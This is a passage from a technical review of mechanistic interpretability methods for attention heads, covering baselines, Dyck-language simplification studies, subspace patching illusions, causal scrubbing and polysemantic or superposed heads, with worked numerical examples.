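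For a description that keeps k directions, the usual baseline is a random subspace with k dimensions. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) uses one to test matrices that convert a model's hidden states into a form its output layer can decode. Keeping the best 64 dimensions of a full matrix raised the error by 54%, while projecting onto 64 random dimensions raised it more than tenfold. This baseline is usually weak, as it was for the counting subspace in Haiku. A stronger baseline draws the random directions from the part of the space that the head's queries and keys occupy. Another option is to rotate the queries and keys together, the control suggested earlier for singular vectors.

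The last baseline is a description fitted to an untrained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers found apparent responses to emotion in a dead salmon's brain because they had not corrected for the number of tests. In the paper's language-model counterpart, a simple classifier could partly predict the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences from the activations of a BERT model with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) finds that several common scores for sparse autoencoders do not always separate a trained model from a random one.

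A researcher can randomise the whole model, or only the layer under study. The second option keeps the real inputs, so it shows how much of the match was already present before the head did anything. The scores need care, because an untrained head often has small attention scores and a nearly uniform pattern, which almost any mild description matches. It is fairer to compare how much of the distance from the uniform pattern each description removes:

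1 − JSD(description) / JSD(uniform).

In the example above, this is 0.94 on input A and −0.58 on input B. *The Dead Salmons* notes that 20 randomised copies are enough for a test at the 5% level. If the trained head beats all 20, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048.

### Simplified heads on bracket languages

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on small transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. Their main task used a Dyck language, a set of strings of correctly balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types and at most 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

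The models had two layers, one head per layer and 32 dimensions. The researchers trained them on 200,000 sentences with three random seeds. In the trained models, the first head appeared to help compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second attended to the unmatched bracket. The researchers replaced parts of the second head and tested on sets of 20,000 sentences:

- Familiar structures, where the sequence of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training but the bracket types were different.
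- New structures, split into sentences of up to 32 tokens and longer ones. The split was necessary because the familiar structures were all short, so a fall in the match could otherwise have been an effect of length.
- Deeper nesting than in training.

On closing brackets at least 10 positions from their partners, the original models' accuracy was perfect for familiar structures, nearly perfect for new ones and about 75% for deeper nesting.

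The researchers tried three simplifications. The first used singular value decomposition on the keys and queries from 1,000 training sentences to find the k directions along which they varied most, then projected keys and queries onto those directions. The second grouped the keys and the queries into clusters and replaced each vector with its cluster's centre. The third, one-hot attention, put all the weight on the key with the highest score and needed no fitting data.

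On familiar structures, a simplified model with four dimensions matched nearly 100% of the original model's predictions. On new structures, the simplified model deviated considerably from the original, which still solved them almost perfectly. Clustering produced the same kind of gap, so a researcher who trusted either simplification would have underestimated how well the model handles new structures.

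On the shorter new structures, the simplified head generally attended too early by an even number of positions. Matching brackets always have an even number of tokens between them, and the keys and queries strongly encoded whether the depth was odd or even. The simplification preserved this parity but represented the exact depth less precisely. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified head failed at depths 11 and 12, just beyond the training range, in cases where the original model succeeded.

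One-hot attention was faithful on every test set except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better than the model. The original head sometimes gave the correct bracket the highest weight but spread so much weight over others that the model made a mistake. One-hot attention removed these mistakes, so its score overestimated how well the model would generalise.

The projection depends on the basis inside the head, so an equivalent set of weights could lose different information at the same k. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues do not discuss this. Using the singular vectors of the QK matrix avoids the problem.

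The researchers then trained models with four layers and four heads per layer to predict the next character in about 202,000 Java functions, and projected one head at a time. Agreement with the original model was consistently higher on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The difference was statistically significant at every number of dimensions (p ≤ 0.005), though each test compared only three trained models. There was no clear gap on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because in real code the surrounding text also helps to predict the bracket.

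The gap was largest for closing brackets and for words that had already appeared in the function. Much of it came from one head that behaved like an induction head. When the researchers reduced this head to 16 of its 64 dimensions, agreement on repeated words was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. This fits the earlier finding that heads comparing whole tokens need many direction pairs.

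In a smaller experiment on SCAN, a task of translating instructions into commands, the researchers found no clear gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, and a small one when sequences were longer than in training. All of these experiments are from 2024 and used small models, and the researchers simplified only one head at a time.

### Later tests, including larger models

Later work found similar problems with other kinds of description. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to split the output of each head in GPT-2 small into features, and described the features with rules such as "'If' earlier in the text, and 'then' now". They then tested whether the rules could predict when a feature was active. About 100 rules described a majority of the features well, but the match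 was worse in later layers. The test was also fairly easy because, for each feature, it used the 100 texts where the feature was strongest and 100 where it was absent, and left out the weak cases.

Their experiment with inserted words is a good example of changing an input in a known way. One feature is active near the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://". But if the text contains "twitter", that word draws attention away and suppresses the feature. Between 5 and 25% of the texts that matched a rule also contained a distracting feature like this. When they added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of a text, the original feature became weaker with each copy. A rule that lists only what activates the feature implies no change, and a test on ordinary held-out text would mostly miss this error.

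Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, show that a head itself can change its behaviour on new inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets is valid. In the training data, a model could succeed either by counting opening and closing brackets or by checking the nesting. The test strings had equal numbers of both brackets but incorrect nesting.

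Many models had heads that tracked violations, which are positions where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. The most common type attended to violations if the last bracket was a violation, and to the other positions if not. The last bracket is never a violation in the test strings, so by this description the heads should attend to the other positions. A quarter of these heads consistently attended to violations instead.

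The same study shows why accuracy on familiar inputs is a poor score. Bracket tasks allow many working solutions. Giving every head a uniform attention pattern lowered accuracy on training-like strings by only 0.6% on average, so even a poor description of these heads could have passed a test on those strings. The same replacement changed accuracy on the test strings substantially, and the two effects were only weakly correlated across models (0.24).

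Hayes and colleagues ran the broadest test on larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters. They fitted their programs on simple children's stories, then replaced heads in order of how well the programs matched them. Their main text gives an average match of 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, but an appendix gives 61% and 67% for the first two. In the best case, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity on the stories by an average of 16%. At every level of replacement in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs did less damage than removing the same heads, which is good evidence that they capture some of what the heads do. In TinyLlama, the programs did better than removal only once about a quarter of the heads were replaced.

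Hayes and colleagues used six question-answering tasks as an out-of-distribution test, and accuracy held up with 30 to 40% of the heads replaced. But removing the same heads gave nearly the same accuracy until about half of the heads were gone in GPT-2, and about a third in TinyLlama. Over that range, the result shows that the tasks hardly depend on these heads, not that the programs describe them. Each task had only 200 test questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. They do not report how well the patterns themselves matched on these questions, so the size of the generalisation gap in larger models is unclear.

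*Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many direction pairs it takes to reproduce a whole attention pattern. It takes the table of scores for a text of 256 tokens, subtracts each row's average, and keeps only the table's strongest direction pairs. Across five models and five texts, the median share of attention that ended up on the wrong tokens was 16 to 23% with 10 pairs, 9 to 15% with 20 pairs and 2.5 to 7% with 40 pairs. A description fixed in advance, with the same number of pairs, would probably do worse, because these pairs were computed from the same scores they had to reproduce.

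### Signs that a description fits its data and not the head

- The match falls sharply just outside the fitting data, as it did at depths 11 and 12. The researcher can refit the description with some of the new inputs included. If the match recovers, the form was right but the directions or cluster centres were tied to the sample. If it doesn't, the description leaves out something the head uses, possibly a feature that varies too little to show up among the main directions.
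- Adding directions, clusters or rules keeps improving the match on the fitting texts but not on held-out ones.
- Two samples of the same kind of text give different descriptions with equally good scores. *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit in such a case, rather than choosing one. A good score does not guarantee that a description resembles the original. In the study of hidden states, a matrix trained from the start with rank 64 came within 7% of the full matrix's error, but it was a different solution and not a compressed copy.
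- The average pattern, a description of another head, or a description fitted to a randomised copy does about as well.
- The errors go in one direction, as when the simplified bracket head kept attending too early by an even number of positions. Random noise would spread them more evenly, so a consistent error points to a missing feature.
- The description does better at the task than the model does, as one-hot attention did on deep nesting.
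- An inserted word that should make no difference according to the description changes where the head attends.

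## Intervening on the geometry to test whether the model uses it

A description can reproduce a head's attention pattern and still be wrong about its cause. Suppose a head attends to capitalised words. In English prose, a capitalised word in the middle of a sentence is usually a name, so a researcher could find a direction that separates names from other words, compute attention scores from it and match the head closely on new text. The researcher would find the mistake only by changing one property without the other, for example by writing "mary", or by changing only the name component of a token's vector.

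A pattern can also reach a head and have no effect there. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits weight matrices into many small components. One component on the query side of an early attention layer responds strongly to forms of "to be", but it affects the model's output on only some of these words, because a query component changes attention only if an earlier token has a matching key component. Information unrelated to matching can also have no effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, cite a finding by Konrad and colleagues that a pretrained model represents the moral framing of a text along a readable direction. That direction is nearly perpendicular to the one that determines the model's moral judgements, and the framing has no measurable effect on those judgements.

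### Four interventions, from weakest to strongest

The cat and dog head from earlier is small enough to work out what each intervention should do. Each token has a category component and an identity component, and the head's score is twice the product of the categories minus the product of the identities. When "cat" is the query, the attention weights are:

| Change to the head | cat | dog | red | blue |
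|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.87 | under 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Remove the query's category component | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Replace it with the category component of "red" | under 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Delete the identity pair from the weights | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Ablating a subspace replaces a vector's component in that subspace with its average. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, and μ is the average vector over many texts, then x becomes x − U Uᵀ(x − μ). The researcher should make this change only in the head's own query or key input, because changing the residual stream itself also alters the input to every later component. If the head uses the category, it should stop distinguishing dog from blue, as in the second row. The control is another subspace with the same number of dimensions and a similar share of the variance.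 A random subspace is usually too weak a control, as it was in the line-breaking ablation. Even with a good control, ablation shows only that the head needs something in the subspace, not what the subspace represents.

Substitution tests that as well. The researcher runs the model on a base text and a source text and replaces x_base with

x_base + U Uᵀ(x_source − x_base).

The description now has to predict a specific new behaviour, not just damage. A cat query whose category is replaced with that of "red" should attend to blue. As controls, substituting from a source text with the same category should change nothing, and substituting the whole vector shows how large an effect the other text can have at that point. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) patches a subspace in Qwen2.5 models, ablates it, and isolates it by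 removing everything else. It compares the results with those from a random subspace and from a patch that uses the subspace computed from the target context itself.

A weight edit applies to every text, so the researcher must predict its effect on all of them. Replacing W_Q with W_Q(I − u_k u_kᵀ) removes exactly the term σ_k u_k v_kᵀ from the QK matrix and leaves the OV matrix unchanged. In the toy head, deleting the identity pair should make cat attend equally to itself and to dog. As a control, the researcher should delete another direction pair whose terms are about as large on the same texts. The researcher should also check that deleting the original pair barely changes the loss on texts where that pair contributes little. The eigenvalue edits to L1H5 changed only a score table, and Gupta and colleagues changed the key spectrum during training, so neither was a test of this kind.

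An edit can also install a new rule, such as a different offset in a line-breaking head, and this is less likely to succeed by accident. But a successful edit at one place in the model doesn't prove that the model normally does the job there. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite Hase and colleagues (2023), who found that patching can locate a fact in one place while editing the fact works in another.

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, reverses the approach. The researcher replaces everything the description treats as irrelevant, rather than what it treats as important, with values from other texts. If the description is right, the model should keep working. For example, the description of the even-number head is that the last "+" in 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 + finds the latest even number and copies it. Under this description, the keys depend only on the arrangement of even and odd numbers.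 The researcher can therefore take the keys from 2 7 + 0 8 3 1 +, which has the same arrangement, keep the value of the 6, and take the other values from random sequences. The model should still predict 6. If the head attended more to larger even numbers, the new keys could move its attention and the test would fail.

The usual score compares the loss after scrubbing with the loss of the original model and the loss when the researcher resamples everything:

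share recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original).

With losses of 4.0, 3.2 and 3.0, the share is 0.8. A vague description can score well. One that treats every detail as important gets a perfect 1 because it leaves nothing to replace. The control is therefore a rival description that allows about as much resampling, such as "copy the latest number, even or odd". Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average loss, so the researcher should also look at individual texts.

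All four methods create internal states that the model may never produce by itself, and scrubbing creates the most. A test can therefore fail because the description is wrong or because the combination of values is unnatural.

### Finding what caused a head to attend

These tests start from a subspace the researcher already suspects. Franco and Crovella (2025) instead search for one. Given a head and a pair of tokens it attends between, they look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that, if those components had not written to that subspace, the head would not have attended as it did.

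The search first splits relative attention into terms for the head's direction pairs, as described earlier, and keeps the smallest set C of pairs whose terms add up to the total. For cat attending to dog, with a relative attention of 4, C contains both pairs. The method then divides this total among the earlier components. If component c wrote o_c to the query token, its contribution is

Σ_{k in C} σ_k (u_k · o_c)(v_k · (x_j − x̄)).

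Suppose the token embedding contributes 2.5 to the relative attention, the first feed-forward layer 1.8 and an earlier head −0.3. The first two add up to 4.3, more than the total of 4, so they form the set. Removing what they wrote into the subspace leaves −0.3.

This step guarantees that the key's attention weight is at most the uniform weight, 1/m, because its relative attention is now zero or negative. In a text of 20 tokens, that limit is 0.05. The guarantee covers one head on one text, with the head's other inputs held fixed, and it doesn't require a second text or a trained replacement model.

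Applying the same step to each head it finds, the method traces a circuit back through the model. Franco, Rohr and colleagues later compared it with their revised version on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The revision removes candidates until the head's softmax weight on the token falls below a threshold. On indirect object identification, the average sizes were:

| Model | Original: nodes | Original: connections | Revised: nodes | Revised: connections |
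|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 639 | 85 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 354 | 76 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 7,086 | 87 | 215 |

Many components in the original traces were therefore unnecessary for the attention they were supposed to explain. The original sets were smallest only when measured by relative attention. The revised version isn't guaranteed to find the smallest set either, because it removes candidates greedily and sets the threshold by a rule of thumb.

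A signal can cause attention without affecting the model's answer, so both papers also intervened on the signals and measured performance on the task. Franco and Crovella report that the interventions affected performance even though the residual stream vectors stayed very similar to the originals. In the later study, the cosine between the vectors before and after ablation was close to 0.99, and their lengths hardly changed. This makes it unlikely that the effect came from general damage, but the ablation could still have put the model in an unnatural state, because a change that is small compared with the whole vector can be large in the few directions that a head reads.

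### Effects through a pathway the model does not normally use

Substitution can also succeed for a misleading reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network that has one input x, three hidden units and one output. The hidden units are h_1 = x, h_2 = 0 and h_3 = x, and the output is 2h_2 + h_3. The output comes entirely from h_3. The unit h_1 has no connection to the output, and h_2 is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

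With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), which differ by (4, 0, 4). Patching only the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds the component of this difference along v, which is (2, 2, 0), to the base state. The patched state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for the source input, although the patch did not change h_3. The patch takes information about the input from h_1 and changes the output through h_2, although the network uses neither.

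Makelov and colleagues suggest two checks. One is to remove the part of the direction that can't affect the output and patch again. In the example, removing the h_1 entry leaves (0, 1, 0), and patching along this direction does nothing because h_2 is zero in both runs. The other is to compare how much real examples vary along the two parts of the direction. If they vary much less along the part that affects the output, the effect probably runs through a dormant pathway.

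They also found the pattern in GPT-2 small, on the indirect object identification task. Patching one direction in a feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, whereas patching the layer's whole output increased it by 8%. They argue that subspaces of the residual stream are less prone to the illusion, and they validated one such direction as faithful to the model's computation.

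In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation and suggest that substantiated cases could be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". The disagreement depends partly on what the experiment is supposed to establish. A researcher who wants to know what a model could do under intervention can count the effect as real. But a description of a head is a claim about what the head does on ordinary text, so when testing a description, an effect through a dormant pathway is a false positive.

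Tanyel and Ayvaz make the size of such effects easier to judge by comparing every learned direction with whole-state patching, which copies the entire vector from the source text and involves no training. For small changes, the effect of patching a unit direction d is approximately

e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ),

where Δ is the difference between the two states and w is the gradient of the output. Over any complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of the whole state. In the toy network, w = (0, 2, 1), so the whole state has an effect of 4. The direction v also has an effect of 4, the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 has −4, and (0, 0, 1) has 4. One part can have a larger effect than the whole, but only if the rest pushes the output back.

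The direction halfway between w and Δ gives the largest possible effect. For a single pair of inputs, this effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole state, where θ is the angle between w and Δ. In the toy network, θ is about 72 degrees and the largest effect is 8.3, about twice that of the whole state. A training method that rewards larger effects will tend towards this direction.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this with distributed alignment search, a widely used method that trains a direction so that patching it produces the source text's answer. When patched just before the output, a direction trained with the usual objective had 3.0 times the effect of replacing the whole input in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 2.0 to 4.8 times across six small models. Across fourteen models, changing only the objective, so that it targeted the effect of replacing the whole input, brought the result close to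 that effect, so most of the excess came from the objective.

Attention heads are involved in many of these effects. The next table gives example effects from a movie review and one other sentence, as multiples of the effect of replacing the whole input. For the last column, the researchers kept later attention patterns as they were in the base run.

| Place | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction, attention frozen |
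|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Last position, just before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "very" in the other sentence, layer 12 | about 0 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

At "cherished", the learned direction changed where later heads attended, and nearly all of its effect disappeared when their attention patterns were held fixed. The last row shows an unusually large effect for a case where whole-state patching has none. The median effect in such cases was 0.04.

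The dispute remains open, although recent work has clarified what a successful patch can establish. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that a successful match is uninformative if the researcher allows any mapping between a model's states and the variables of an explanation. Grant and colleagues (2026) distinguish unnatural states that make no difference to behaviour from those that activate hidden pathways. Tanyel and Ayvaz concede that their comparison of effect sizes doesn't settle whether such an effect counts as an illusion. The comparison would also miss the misleading direction in the toy network, which has the same effect as the whole state, and would flag the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated, which has a larger effect than the whole vector (140.7% against 123.6%). A researcher therefore needs the checks for dormant directions as well as the comparison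 of effect sizes.

Singular vectors of a QK matrix come from the weights, so no training objective has inflated their effects. But substituting the query's component along one singular vector from another text can still change the attention score far more than substituting the whole query would, because the terms of the score can largely cancel, as 5 and −4 do.

### An uncertainty axis that the model could do without

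A large change in geometry can also leave behaviour almost unchanged. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) checked whether larger models have the geometry they had reported in small transformers: values ordered by uncertainty, nearly perpendicular keys, and attention that sharpens from layer to layer. To test whether the values track evidence, they wrote prompts with up to eight labelled examples, such as "happy is positive", and computed how uncertain an ideal Bayesian reasoner would be after each number of examples.

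| Model | Value variance in two directions: mixed prompts | The same: mathematics prompts | Fall in attention entropy across layers | Correlation of main axis with ideal uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 99.7% | 99.9% | 82% | about 0.70 |
| Phi-2 | 60.6% | 63.5% | 86% | about 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.4% | 73.6% | 31% | about 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.1% | 48.1% | 65% | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 14.1% | 39.1% | 5% | 0.03 |

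The last column reports absolute values, and for Qwen and DeepSeek it describes the last layer's hidden states instead of value vectors. The ordering by uncertainty persisted in four of these models but vanished in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses its keys and values. Sharpening varied widely between architectures. Shuffling the labels removed the movement along the axis, while replacing the words with unrelated tokens preserved it. This is fairly good evidence that the axis follows the evidence in the prompt and not just its format.

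The claim about keys is much weaker. Agarwal and colleagues measured the columns of W_K, not the keys of real tokens, and found average cosines of 0.11 to 0.13 in Pythia-410M. Random vectors with 1,024 entries, the same number as the columns, would average about 0.025, so the columns are less perpendicular than random vectors. The reported improvement is relative to untrained weights, where they measured 0.35 to 0.45.

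They then intervened in Pythia-410M only. At each layer, they found the direction along which the values varied most across 200 prompts, oriented it toward higher model uncertainty, and removed it from the values on 300 other prompts. Removing it at five of the 24 layers reduced the direction's correlation with uncertainty from 0.27 to 0.07, but changed the model's error and its correlation with the ideal reasoner by less than 1%. Removing random directions instead slightly improved both.

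The fall in the correlation is less informative than it looks. A complete cut sets every value's component along the axis to zero, so hardly anything remains to correlate with uncertainty. Cutting a random direction perpendicular to the axis doesn't change that component. The contrast between the two cuts therefore follows almost entirely from how the researchers defined them, and the main finding is the behavioural result.

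Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the axis is a trace of the model's inference, not the mechanism that performs it, and that their results rule out a bottleneck along one axis or several. The first conclusion is plausible, but the second is too strong. They removed one direction per layer, in a fraction of the layers, and chose it because it carried the most variance, although its correlation with uncertainty was modest. The removal also affected only what heads pass on through their values, so the same information could still travel through the residual stream and the feed-forward layers.

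### Reading a null result

Before treating a null result as evidence that the model doesn't use a pattern, the researcher has to show that the experiment could have detected an effect. A null result for one direction in a head's output means little if replacing the entire output with its value for another text doesn't change the answer either. It also means little if the intervention didn't change the head's attention pattern, or if the model was so confident that a large change in its logits barely affected the loss.

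When a model is confident, removing a head that matters may barely change the loss, even if no other component responds to the removal. Suppose the model chooses between two answers, and two heads each add 3 to the difference between their raw scores, or logits. With both heads, the difference is 6 and the loss is 0.002. Removing either head leaves a difference of 3 and a loss of 0.05, which looks negligible. Removing both leaves a difference of 0 and a loss of 0.69. Each head has a large effect on the loss only when the other is missing, so measuring the loss after removing one head at a time doesn't reveal their shared role. Measuring the logit difference instead would show each head's contribution of 3 after a single ablation.

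Compensation is different because other components change what they do after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues named it the hydra effect in 2023, and others call it self-repair. Wang and colleagues had already found backup heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name more strongly when the usual name-copying heads are removed. Suppose head A adds 3 to a logit difference of 4, and head B adds 2 only when A is missing. Removing A lowers the difference by 1. If the researcher repeats the ablation with B's output fixed at its original value, the difference falls by 3, so B's compensation was 2. Fixing only the later heads' attention patterns would miss any compensation through their values or through feed-forward layers.

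These cases are common enough that we should expect a null result for a single head in many tasks. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam and colleagues (2025) trained an adjustable gate on every head in several Llama 3 models and sorted heads by whether they helped, hindered or did not affect a task. They found several sparse sets of heads that were each sufficient for the same task, and a head's role depended on which other heads were active. A head that appears irrelevant in one test may therefore be important to the task when a different set of heads is active.

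For the uncertainty axis in Pythia-410M, a better experiment would replace the component instead of deleting it. The researcher could take the axis value from a prompt with eight examples and insert it into the residual stream of a prompt with one example, at every layer where the axis exists. If the model uses the axis, it should become more certain by a predictable amount. As controls, the researcher should also insert the axis value from another one-example prompt, which should change nothing, and the whole vector from the eight-example prompt, which should have a clear effect. If the whole vector changed the model's certainty and the axis value did not, that would be much stronger evidence that the model doesn't use the axis than the null result from deleting the component.

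## Heads that do several jobs and jobs shared between heads

Nearly every description tested so far has covered a single attention head. This approach fails when one head does several unrelated jobs, because a description of one job leaves out the rest. It also fails when several heads share a job, because each head's output then makes sense only when added to the other heads' outputs.

### A head with three jobs

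Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, present a tool from Anthropic for browsing what a head does across ordinary text. They used it on a head that helps Claude 3.5 Haiku measure the width of a line, the only job for which earlier work had studied it. On a broad sample of text, the head attended in three different situations:

- From a newline to the previous newline, which was the known job.
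- From the end of a year to its beginning. Haiku splits the years 1000 to 1999 into "1" and the last three digits, and in 1776 the head attends from "776" to "1".
- From a later piece of a long word to an earlier one, such as from "ability" to "interpret".

Few examples fell outside these three groups. Researchers call a head like this polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things.

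Different tokens can still have similar representations inside a head, so Luger and colleagues took the token pairs for which the head wrote the largest outputs and applied principal component analysis to the queries, keys and outputs. The three groups separated in all three plots. The clusters among queries and keys are weak evidence, because newlines, digits and word endings are already separated in the head's input. The separation of the outputs is more useful, because later layers could distinguish the three jobs using this head's output alone.

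A neuron in a feed-forward layer writes along one direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to tell which one occurred. But a head writes in many directions, so it can be polysemantic without any superposition, as Luger and colleagues point out. They have not determined whether the line-width head also shares its jobs with other heads.

One can also identify a head's job correctly but get its limits wrong. The attention patterns and the features behind individual scores both suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. Luger and colleagues then kept the prompt fixed and changed only the year. The head attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones, so a rule written from examples would have been wrong for 1987 to 1999.

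### What strong examples and task prompts leave out

Researchers often describe a head from the texts where it attends most strongly. Suppose that in a million tokens, a head attends from 5,000 year endings with a weight of about 0.95, 20,000 word endings with about 0.7, and 3,000 newlines with about 0.5. The 16 strongest examples will all be years, although the head attends from four times as many word endings.

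HeadVis addresses this by grouping attention patterns by their largest weight, so that a researcher sees moderate and weak cases as well as strong ones. The sample from each group also has to be large enough. If a job accounts for 5% of the cases in a group, 16 random draws will miss it 44% of the time, and 60 draws will miss it about 5% of the time. It also makes sense to group the cases by the size of the head's output and sample again, because the principal component plots in HeadVis use only the pairs with the largest outputs and could miss a job for which the head's output is small.

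Prompts built for one task also show only part of what a head does. Earlier work had described another head in Haiku as selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the head's strongest examples on ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. Selecting cases by attention weight has a similar effect. Franco and Crovella, who counted direction pairs only where a head attended strongly, note that strongly negative terms in the score help determine when a head does not attend. A short list of direction pairs that explains the strong cases can therefore leave the rest of the head's behaviour unexplained.

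### When the jobs do not separate

Broad sampling doesn't always produce a clear list of a head's jobs. The answer-selection head's queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues then split individual scores into contributions from pairs of sparse features, and found the same template each time. The key token held content that the model had marked as relevant, the model was about to produce such content at the query token, and the head copied it. The features that filled this template were completely different for a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification and a dialogue.

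Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head does one general job. Several features for "relevant content" are almost perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. Closeness among keys depends on the basis inside the head, so a firmer check would be to measure whether the head's real queries give those features similar scores. They also say that they lack a description precise enough to test on every example, so their guess is hard to refute.

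A head that mostly attends between places, people and teams was even harder to describe. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, though one is foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city, against 20% by chance. The rule was much less clear on ordinary text, and some of the head's examples had nothing to do with places.

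One puzzling example did turn out to be related. In a text about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", where an earlier head had written features about Zambia. Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia cut the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08. The median weight for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, so the rule about things that don't belong explains some of the drop, but the original sentence was also unusually strong. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

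### Separate directions inside one head

If a head does several jobs, the natural smaller unit is a direction pair. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, applied singular value decomposition to every head and feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small and gave each direction an adjustable multiplier m_k between 0 and 1. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained the multipliers to minimise

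KL(original predictions ‖ masked predictions) + λ Σ_k m_k.

The first term preserves the model's behaviour, and the second switches off as many directions as possible. Switching off a direction in the OV matrices or feed-forward layers replaces its value with the value from a similar prompt that has a different answer. Switching off a direction in the QK matrices removes it.

| Task | Directions switched off | Accuracy, masked and original | Exact match |
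|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 91.3% | 0.70, 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 96.8% | 0.75, 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Predicting a later year | 95.2% | not applicable | 0.33 |

The pronoun result is good, but the year result is poor if "exact match" means the same top prediction. Two models can give different years and both be right, since many later years are acceptable answers, but a description with this score still doesn't reproduce the original model closely.

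Ahmad and colleagues then examined L9H6, a head that copies names. Three of its 64 QK directions had recognisable roles. The strongest, S1, responded almost only to the first token of the text. S7 gave positive scores to names and negative ones to verbs, for example 2.78 to "Mary" and −4.33 to "went". After division by √64, this gap of 7.11 multiplies the ratio of the attention weight on "Mary" to that on "went" by about 2.4. S28 also favoured names, scoring the first "Kevin" in a sentence 5.22 and the repeat 2.07.

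They interpret these as independent computations that share a head. However, the decomposition makes the directions perpendicular whatever the head does, so this isn't evidence that the computations are independent. S7 and S28 add to the same score and both raise it for names, which fits a single job of finding names. S1 looks like an attention sink. The line-width head is a clearer example of a head with several jobs, because its three groups involve different pairs of tokens in different texts.

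Interventions on the OV side are somewhat stronger evidence. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the activations along several gender-related directions with their averages for the opposite gender, and the model's pronoun switched. But they also multiplied the singular values, by 20 in one set of tests, which pushes the model far outside its usual range. They acknowledge that they tested one small model on three tasks and did not determine the causal role of each direction.

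*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) has the advantage of covering both what a head selects and what it moves. In its account, information passes between two tokens when they activate a pair of QK singular vectors and a reading direction of the OV matrix, and all of these have large singular values. The requirement of large singular values is doubtful, though, because the largest score terms in Pythia-160M often came from pairs with small singular values.

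### One job spread over several heads

The reverse problem is attention superposition, in which a layer spreads attention-based rules over combinations of heads and so stores more rules than it has heads. A model might do this because, as the earlier example showed, a single head cannot handle both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" without errors.

Two heads can handle three such phrases. Suppose head A attends to "keep" from "in" and "under", and head B attends to "keep" from "at" and "under". Head A adds 3 to the logit of "mind", −3 to "bay" and 2 to "control". Head B adds −3, 3 and 2 to the same logits. A head writes nothing when it doesn't attend to "keep".

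| Current word | Heads that attend to "keep" | mind | bay | control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | A | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| at | B | −3 | 3 | 2 |
| under | A and B | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The model predicts the right word every time, but the rule for "under" appears only when the heads' outputs are added together. A researcher who studied only head A would see it attend from "under" to "keep" and raise "mind" more than "control", which looks like a mistake.

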